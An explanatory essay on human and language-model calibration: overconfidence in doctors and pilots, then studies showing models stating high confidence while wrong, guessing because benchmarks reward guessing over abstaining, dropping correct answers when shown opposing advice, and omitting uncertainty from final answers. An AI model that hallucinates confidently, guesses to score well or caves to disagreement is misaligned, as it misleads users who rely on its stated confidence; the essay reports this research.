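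This effect appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than the share of correct answers does. It nearly always does, because each answer is either right or wrong, while stated confidence stays between 50% and 100%. By Merkle's calculations, the random error in people's reports would have to be roughly five times as large as existing estimates for the effect to disappear. Both perfectly calibrated people and bored students who state their confidence without reading the questions show the effect, so it cannot be used to tell whether someone's reasoning is faulty.

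Researchers also disagree about how the choice of questions affects measured overconfidence. Those who write quizzes may favour questions with surprising answers, which make people look more overconfident than they are in daily life. Studies that drew questions at random from a subject, such as the populations of countries, found less overconfidence or none. Critics replied that random questions are easier. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the two-answer studies and found that the difference between selected and random questions remained after they accounted for difficulty. When they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck, the hard-easy effect almost vanished.

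Other researchers disputed the idea that overconfidence is only an artefact. Harvey (1997) objected that its proponents seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. In 2000, *Psychological Review* published *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*, a direct critique of Erev and colleagues. But direct evidence for a mental cause has been hard to find. An early experiment reduced overconfidence by asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong, but Sieck (2007) notes that later researchers had difficulty replicating the result.

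Moore and Healy avoided some of these problems by deciding in advance which quizzes were hard, and by asking about whole scores. But their hard quizzes had an average score of 0.71, so almost any error in a student's estimate would be an overestimate. The critics are probably right that the hard-easy effect is poor evidence of irrationality. But a doctor who claims to be 90% sure and is right 75% of the time still gives patients misleading information, even if the difference comes from random error.

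### Calibration in different professions

Some professionals are very well calibrated. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied American weather forecasters who gave daily probabilities of rain. When the forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time, and their other probabilities were similarly accurate.

Geopolitical forecasters can do almost as well. The superforecasters described earlier came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. Moore and other researchers analysed three years of results and found that the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Among forecasters who received training and worked in teams, the gap was about 1 point.

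Doctors did much worse in a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, which the malpractice insurer CRICO describes in *Bold and Wrong*. The researchers gave 118 American doctors written descriptions of four patients, two easier to diagnose and two harder. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

If 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, the physicians overrated their chances on the harder cases by nearly 60 percentage points. The comparison is rough because they rated their confidence on a scale instead of stating probabilities. There were also only two hard cases, and the researchers may have picked unusually misleading ones. But luck and random error are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

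In a broader review, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025) collected 77 studies, 33 of which checked whether doctors' and nurses' confidence matched their accuracy. It often did not, but some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, especially among trainees. Years of experience did not reliably improve the match. The reviewers suggest that experience and the amount of information affect confidence more, while knowledge and the quality of information affect accuracy more. In one study, for example, clinicians became more confident when they were given extra details about a patient that had no diagnostic value. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, and more than half used written cases instead of real patients.

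Feedback is the usual explanation for the difference between professions. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who recovered without help or went to another hospital. Aiyer and colleagues warn that doctors can treat this silence as a sign that they were right. Feedback during training has improved calibration in some medical studies.

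The laboratory evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence is weaker. When 150 people answered general-knowledge questions in one experiment, immediate feedback had no significant effect on their overconfidence. In another, feedback after every answer on difficult tasks helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones but had no effect on calibration. Fast feedback is therefore unlikely to fully explain why weather forecasters are well calibrated. They also answer almost the same question every day and state their forecasts as numbers that others can check.

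### What people do when they doubt themselves

Doubt makes people look for more evidence. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, studied the brain activity that links doubt to this behaviour. Some of the same researchers had demonstrated the behaviour a year earlier. They had 20 people make quick visual judgements, some from weak evidence and some from evidence that varied. People were equally accurate on both kinds but less confident when the evidence varied. When they could ask for more information before answering, they did so more often for the judgements they felt less confident about. The researchers found the same result with 50 new participants.

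Participants were equally accurate in both conditions, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain why they searched more in one of them. They also misdirected some of their effort, since they were no more likely to be wrong in that condition.

Low confidence can also lead people to seek advice. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung describe recent theories in which a person's confidence guides when they seek advice and how much weight they give it.

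Aiyer and colleagues report similar behaviour in hospitals. In one study, less confident American hospital doctors ordered more tests. In another, better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when unsure. In a third, experienced clinicians were no more accurate in their first diagnoses than inexperienced ones, but were more willing to change them.

Nearly all the research shows that changing an answer on a multiple-choice test usually helps, though many students believe they should stay with their first choice. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), report that most changes are from wrong to right and that people who change answers usually improve their scores. In one set of exams they examined, about half of the changes were from wrong to right and a quarter were from right to wrong. The students in these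 studies chose which answers to change, presumably because they had noticed a mistake or remembered something, so the results do not mean that students should change answers at random.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the mistaken belief to regret. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one thinks "if only I had left it alone" and remembers the mistake. A student who keeps a wrong answer feels less regret and forgets it sooner. People may also dislike changing their minds. Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* describes research in which people were less satisfied with a decision they had reached by changing their minds, even when the outcome was the same.

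### What caution costs

Doubt can also cause harm. Aiyer and colleagues link underconfidence to delayed treatment and unnecessary tests. They also cite an estimate that unnecessary treatment cost the US health system between $158 billion and $226 billion in 2011. Underconfidence can account for only part of that cost, since studies have linked needless prescriptions to both overconfidence and underconfidence.

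One reason for excessive caution is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron demonstrated it in 1990 with an imaginary flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. A parent who wanted only the best chance of survival for their child would accept any vaccine with a risk below 10 in 10,000. Most participants would accept only a much lower risk. In terms of the threshold rule, a parent who refuses the vaccine at any risk above 5 in 10,000 is treating a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu, because it would result from something they did.

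Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later questioned whether the vaccination experiments showed a bias. The evidence about blame is stronger. In a 1991 experiment, people were told about a tennis player who knew his opponent was allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. They judged him more harshly if he recommended the dressing than if he said nothing while the opponent ordered it. A larger replication in 2020 found the same result. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled 21 samples and found a moderate omission bias on average. The effects were larger on moral judgement and blame than on decisions, so the bias may affect how people judge others more than how they act themselves.

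Fear of blame can also make people do too much. *Defensive medicine* is care that a doctor gives, or avoids giving, mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In a 2005 survey of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, David Studdert and colleagues found that 93% said they practised it. Most often they ordered tests or referred patients to other doctors, but 42% had also restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding risky procedures or patients with complicated conditions.

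Surveys probably exaggerate the problem, since doctors who dislike lawsuits have a reason to report it. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan used treatment data to compare elderly patients with serious heart disease in American states that had limited malpractice liability and states that had not. The limits reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that the extra care had achieved little. The saving may not apply to medicine as a whole. In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that reduced use of care under a national package of such limits would lower total health spending by only about 0.3%.

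### Pilots who continue an unstable approach

Airline pilots often make the opposite error and continue a landing they should abandon. By a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should have the right speed, rate of descent and alignment with the runway. If it doesn't, the approach is unstable, and the usual rule is to climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around.

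The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, estimates that crews go around after only about 3% of unstable approaches. If 4% of approaches are unstable, crews continue about 388 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000. The foundation considers the failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents.

This habit is hard to correct because nearly all landings that follow an unstable approach end safely, so crews that continue usually see their decision turn out well. Rain is common enough for weather forecasters to learn from outcomes, but a pilot may break the rule for an entire career without an accident.

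Overconfidence is probably only part of the reason crews continue a landing approach that exceeds the limits. A crew nearing the runway has almost completed its plan, and going around means delay, extra fuel and perhaps questions from the airline. Some pilots also consider the limits unrealistic and continue deliberately, which Reason would class as a violation. They have a partial defence, because go-arounds are rare and crews have crashed while flying them badly. The rule exists so that the decision does not depend on how confident the crew feels.

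### Does doubt arise in the right cases?

If people were always less confident when they were wrong, they could use doubt to decide when to check their work. *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) applies this reasoning to medical reference software. Doctors whose confidence is appropriate will consult the software only when they need it. Underconfident doctors will consult it too often, and overconfident doctors will make errors that it could have prevented.

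Discrimination matters more than calibration when people decide which of their judgments to have checked. Suppose a doctor makes 200 diagnoses, gets 40 wrong, and asks for a second opinion on the 50 she is least sure of. Those 50 will include all 40 errors if she discriminates perfectly, but only about 10 if her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy. If she is overconfident about every case but still ranks them correctly, she can pick out the same 50 by asking for help at a higher level of stated confidence.

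People can tell to some extent when their judgments are less reliable. In Moore and Healy's study, students who gave wider ranges for their own scores tended to make larger errors, with a correlation of 0.54. Aiyer and colleagues found that experienced clinicians seem better than novices at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence.

But doubt is least useful for catching errors that people feel certain about. In one study of patients with possible heart failure, doctors were completely sure of 341 judgements that a patient did or did not have the condition, and 24 of those were wrong. Seeking second opinions only when in doubt would have missed all 24. Similarly, in Meyer's study, more confident physicians asked for fewer tests, and confidence was still high on the cases that almost everyone got wrong. The physicians asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but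 according to CRICO they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations.

Telling people to think again is not enough to correct overconfidence. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors: Taking a Second Look is Not Enough* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) examined what happens when doctors decide for themselves which diagnoses to reconsider. Aiyer and colleagues likewise found that general advice to reflect did not seem to improve accuracy or calibration. In one study, asking clinicians to consider specific alternative diagnoses worked better, perhaps because the request applies even when they feel no doubt.

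Certainty also affects how people respond when they learn they were wrong, but the effect depends on whether the certainty is well placed. In *Updating false beliefs* (2023), people with high misplaced certainty were less likely to revise false beliefs after corrective feedback, even when the researchers controlled for measures of closed-mindedness. People with high well-placed certainty were more likely to revise them.

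Jennifer Sloane and colleagues reported in January 2026 that physicians could be highly confident in their approach to a case while considerably uncertain about the final diagnosis. For example, a doctor may not know why a patient has chest pain but be sure that the patient should stay in hospital for monitoring. Physicians coped better with uncertainty about the diagnosis when they were confident in their approach. That confidence could help doctors act despite their doubts, but they can be overconfident about an approach too.

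## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A language model's output can show low confidence in ways that people can observe, such as a low percentage or an "I don't know". Like a doctor's doubt, this signal is useful if it tends to accompany wrong answers, whether or not the model feels anything like doubt.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the token "B" as the model's confidence in answer B. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

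*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) likens implicit measures of a model's confidence to those used in animal experiments, where a rat waits longer for food when it is more confident in its decision. On this view, the real test of whether a model can assess itself is its answer when someone asks how confident it is.

Token probabilities can mislead because they measure how likely a particular wording is. A model may look unsure of a fact because it splits its probability between two phrasings of it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning causes a different problem. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is very likely to come next, whether or not C is right. Outsiders also cannot get usable probabilities from some models.

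Models state percentages as text, and they learned to write text from people. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the percentages stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for a confidence score first and for the answer separately significantly reduced overconfidence.

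Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a useful sign that they are right because invented answers tend to vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes such variation to the lack of a stable belief behind the answers. But a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time, so consistent answers may still be wrong.

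### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were often poorly calibrated, and they popularised a simple correction called temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score $x_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $\tau$ first:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

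A value of $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Researchers choose the value that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a set of practice questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a $\tau$ of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. With this value, if the scores of two answers differ by 3.3, scaling lowers confidence in the higher-scoring answer from 96% to 73%. On two-answer questions, scaling doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so it improves calibration but not discrimination.

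Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a language model, given the right prompt, could estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Larger models gave better-calibrated estimates.

Post-training can undo some of the calibration that a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In pretraining, the penalty grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. A systematically overconfident model could reduce its penalty by spreading its probabilities more evenly, so pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, and these rewards do not depend on accurate probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's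 charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound assured, post-training may also teach a model to state higher confidence.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, where they got only 58.6% right.

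This looks like the hard-easy effect in people, which can come from luck and from random error in their reports. To remove luck, the researchers built LifeEval. In this test, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability for any guess, so the researchers know how hard each question is without waiting for outcomes. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

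The results were much better for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| LifeEval results | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Correlation between stated confidence and real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Percentages that were multiples of 5 | 61.1% | 91.4% |

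The reasoning and chat models guessed about equally well, so they differed almost entirely in how well they judged their guesses. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable probability, overconfidence rose by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 in the chat models.

LifeEval is a favourable test, however, because the difficulty is visible in the question. A one-year margin is plainly harder to hit than a 20-year margin. When a model has never encountered a fact, or has learned it wrongly, the question offers no such clue. Some models may also have been trained on the life tables, which would improve both their guesses and their confidence estimates.

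### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from people's names the way it can learn spelling from regularities. The mathematician Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, using the share of the sample that appears exactly once. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

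OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer, and that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

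Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should decline. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. This is the same rule that told the airport screener when to open a bag, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a needless "I don't know" as the miss.

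Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the effect of scoring in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models from 2025. They then added a simple check, in which each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

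| | Right, wrong, declined | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and one-third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of right answers in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, all four models score higher with the check. Agreement is still an imperfect signal, since a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave after the check were wrong.

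The researchers then told the models how they would score errors and abstentions. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though answering raised the expected score only when confidence was above 75%. Newer models may do better.

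The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores make guessing look good. It does not show how much of models' guessing those scores cause, because the researchers did not train a model under different scoring. The remedy is also limited in practice, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely tell a model how serious an error would be. Even a model that follows announced penalties perfectly would have to work out the stakes itself in ordinary use.

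### Questions that have no answer

A model should abstain from answering some questions however much it knows. If a vet prescribes a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram, for example, nobody can work out the dose for a dog without knowing its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize such questions, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, and others contain a false premise, leave out necessary facts, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Some of the mathematics and science questions were made from solvable problems by deleting everything before the final question.

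One study tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. The rates ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set. Larger Llama models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones, across sizes from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it was right 88% of the time in a manual check, so small differences between models may not be real.

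Two models with extra training in reasoning did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing facts. Sometimes they expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Letting these models reason for longer improved their accuracy on solvable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

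These findings seem to conflict with LifeEval, where reasoning models assessed themselves far more accurately than chat models did, but the tasks make different demands. LifeEval asks for a probability and makes the difficulty plain. An unanswerable question requires a model to notice that something is missing and then stop, even though its training rewarded it for reaching an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct evidence for the effect of that training in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. This is better evidence for the argument about guessing incentives than any comparison of finished models.

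Models may be better at detecting that a question is unanswerable than at saying so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't. If so, developers could improve abstention without making models more knowledgeable. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by giving them carefully written instructions, though they doubt that instructions can fix the underlying weakness. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the leading ones.

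### People and models on the same tasks

Few studies give people and models the same questions and compare their confidence. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five that do. In one, 502 Americans and two chatbots predicted the winners of professional American football games, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct.

| | Predictions that were right | Estimated share | Average size of the gap |
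|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

People were slightly underconfident as a group, but the last column shows that individuals were often far too confident or far too unsure. ChatGPT was significantly better calibrated than the average person. Each chatbot made only one set of predictions a week, for nine or ten weeks, so the chatbot figures are rough. Discrimination was poor for both people and chatbots. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster on the same study, reports correlations between confidence and accuracy of only 0.05 to 0.24, with no difference between people and chatbots. Football may be too unpredictable for anyone to know which of their forecasts are likely to be wrong.

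People and models differed more clearly after they had finished a task. Both had expected to do better than they did, but only people then lowered their estimates, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards. Cash and colleagues note that people can draw on the experience of doing a task, for example by noticing that a name was hard to recall. They presume that chatbots have no equivalent and must rely on features of the question.

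In *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, Wang, Thai and Moore collected 1,208 new photographs of household objects and asked people and four commercial vision systems, which were not language models, to label them. People averaged 75% confidence and 66% accuracy, while the machines averaged 46% and 44%. These averages make the machines look much better calibrated, but the machines listed many labels with low confidence, while people mostly named what they were sure of. Among labels with at least 80% confidence, which a user would be most likely to trust, people were 94% confident and 70% accurate, and the machines were 90% confident and 63% accurate.

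On some expert tasks, a model's confidence can be a good guide to whether its answer is right. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, human experts and models chose between two versions of a study's abstract. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much more probability it assigned to one version than the other. Both the models and the experts were right more often when they were more confident.

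### When models doubt too much

Models also change their answers for poor reasons. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The researchers made up the other model, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. They could also hide Gemma's first answer from it, which is impossible with a person.

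Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the answer, without any new information, made Gemma overconfident by about 21 percentage points. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the other one. The first person's confidence should fall to

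$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

which is still enough to keep the answer. With two options, it makes sense to switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence exceeded about 92%. It usually switched at confidence levels up to 77% even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

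GPT-4o showed both tendencies. The experiment used one calm report of another model's answer, so it does not show how models respond to a user who keeps objecting. But it does give reason to doubt "are you sure?" as a test of an answer, since a model may abandon a correct answer just because someone seems to disagree.

Language models can also be too cautious by preferring to do nothing. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, which suggests a larger version of the omission bias that many people show about vaccines. A model with this bias might advise against an action even if it had estimated the risks correctly, so its reluctance would not be evidence that it was likely to be wrong.

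### Does expressed doubt fall on the wrong answers?

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of American medical exams. The models' stated confidence was consistently above 80%, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high overall, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers. On wrong answers, the models often spread their probability over several options. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was mostly missing from the stated percentages.

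*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports on four models that each answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. They rated their confidence below 8 on 28 of the 948 answers, and 18 of those 28 were wrong. A low rating was therefore a good reason to check an answer. But the models made 224 errors in all, so by a rough calculation, a user who checked only those 28 answers would have missed 206 errors. Raising the cut-off for checking would have helped only if the models had varied their ratings near the top of the scale.

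In most of the language models researchers have tested, expressed hesitation is only a weak sign of error. The best reasoning models are an exception when the wording of a question makes its difficulty apparent. Token probabilities and comparisons of repeated answers are often better warnings, but few chatbot users see either. Cash and colleagues cite research in which people trusted models' answers more than the models' token probabilities justified.

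## When is hesitation worth its cost?

Doubt is useful only if the response to it does less harm than the errors it prevents would. A second opinion takes up a colleague's time, another test delays treatment, and both the colleague and the test can be wrong. For simple cases, mathematicians have worked out how much hesitation is worthwhile.

### When to hand over a case

Engineers faced this problem in the 1950s while building machines to read printed characters. A machine that could not identify a character could either guess or reject it. Chow (1957) assigned losses to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest average loss. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) developed the result, which engineers now call Chow's rule.

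Suppose an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine's best answer has a probability $q$ of being wrong, acting on it has an expected cost of $qL$. A reviewer who errs with probability $r$ brings the expected cost of a handover to $c + rL$. As with the airport screener's threshold, comparing the two costs gives the rule. Handing over is cheaper when $qL > c + rL$, or

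$$q > \frac{c}{L} + r$$

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the reviewer errs 2% of the time, handing a decision to the reviewer costs an average of 5 + 2 = 7. The machine should therefore hand over a decision only when its own chance of error exceeds 7%. At 6% it should act alone, even though the reviewer would make a third as many errors.

With only two possible answers, the rule hands over the uncertain cases in the middle. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a handover is a fifth as bad as an error. The machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and hands over in between. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so its estimates need to be accurate only near the two thresholds.

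The savings depend on knowing which cases are risky. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases at the costs above, and its chance of error is 2% on 800 of them and 20% on the other 200. If it hands over no cases, it makes about 56 errors, which cost 5,600. Handing over every case costs 7,000. Handing over only the 200 risky cases costs 1,400, and the roughly 16 errors on the rest cost 1,600, for a total of 3,000. But if the machine is overconfident and estimates a 5% chance of error on the risky cases, it hands over none of them, and the total cost is again 5,600.

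*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. This could help when a machine is overconfident about one type of answer but accurate about the others.

Reviewers also find some cases harder than others. If the reviewer errs on 30% of one kind of case, the threshold for handing over those cases rises to 35%, so a machine with a 20% chance of error should decide the case itself. *Learning to defer* methods train a machine on the reviewer's past answers as well as the correct ones, so that it can hand over the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better.

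*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested a method that learns when to leave a decision to an expert, using small photographs in 100 categories. The simulated experts were right 94% of the time in the categories they knew and guessed at random in the rest. With experts who knew 30 to 90 categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a simpler method based on confidence scores. This gain is modest, and real experts' strengths are rarely divided so clearly.

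An earlier method failed the same kind of test because it learned never to defer. The machine's error on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring never seemed worthwhile. More recently, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, trained a system to choose both the expert and the information that the expert receives, with a penalty for each.

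### When to stop gathering evidence

A decision-maker who keeps the case can still wait for more evidence. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the *sequential probability ratio test*, a rule for when to stop gathering evidence, for uses such as checking the quality of manufactured goods.

Suppose a batch of goods is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each observation is correct 60% of the time. An observation of "faulty" multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an observation of "sound" divides them by 1.5. An inspector who accepts a 5% error rate stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, and one who accepts a 1% error rate stops at 99 to 1.

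Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to estimate how long this takes. Each observation moves the log odds towards the truth by $(0.6-0.4)\ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$ on average. For a 5% error rate, the log odds must travel $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. They reach the right boundary 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, so the average distance travelled towards the truth is $0.9 \times 2.94 \approx 2.65$. Dividing 2.65 by 0.081 gives about 33 observations. In general, if each observation is right with probability $p$ and the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$,

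$$\text{expected observations} \approx \frac{(1-2\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The last column of the table gives the number of observations needed if the inspector fixes that number in advance and goes with the majority.

| Error rate | Wald's test, on average | Fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 33 | about 65 |
| 1% | about 56 | about 130 |
| 0.1% | about 85 | about 230 |

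Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The test saves observations by stopping early when the evidence happens to be one-sided.

Preventing each additional error takes more observations as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% takes about 23 more observations per decision and prevents 4 errors per 100 decisions, or roughly 570 observations per error prevented. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes more than 3,200 observations per error prevented. Whether the extra observations are worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with the burden of making an observation.

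The proof covers only cases where one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. In other cases, Wald's test can take longer than one with a fixed number of observations, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*. If the observations are no more informative than coin tosses, an inspector using the 99-to-1 rule makes about 130 of them on average, more than twice as many as when the evidence is informative, and the answer is still a guess. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of observations.

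Psychologists explain human reaction times with a model closely related to Wald's test, Roger Ratcliff's *drift diffusion model*. In this model, noisy evidence for one answer or the other builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person responds. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* describes the model as a special case of Wald's test. Moving the boundaries closer together makes decisions faster but less accurate.

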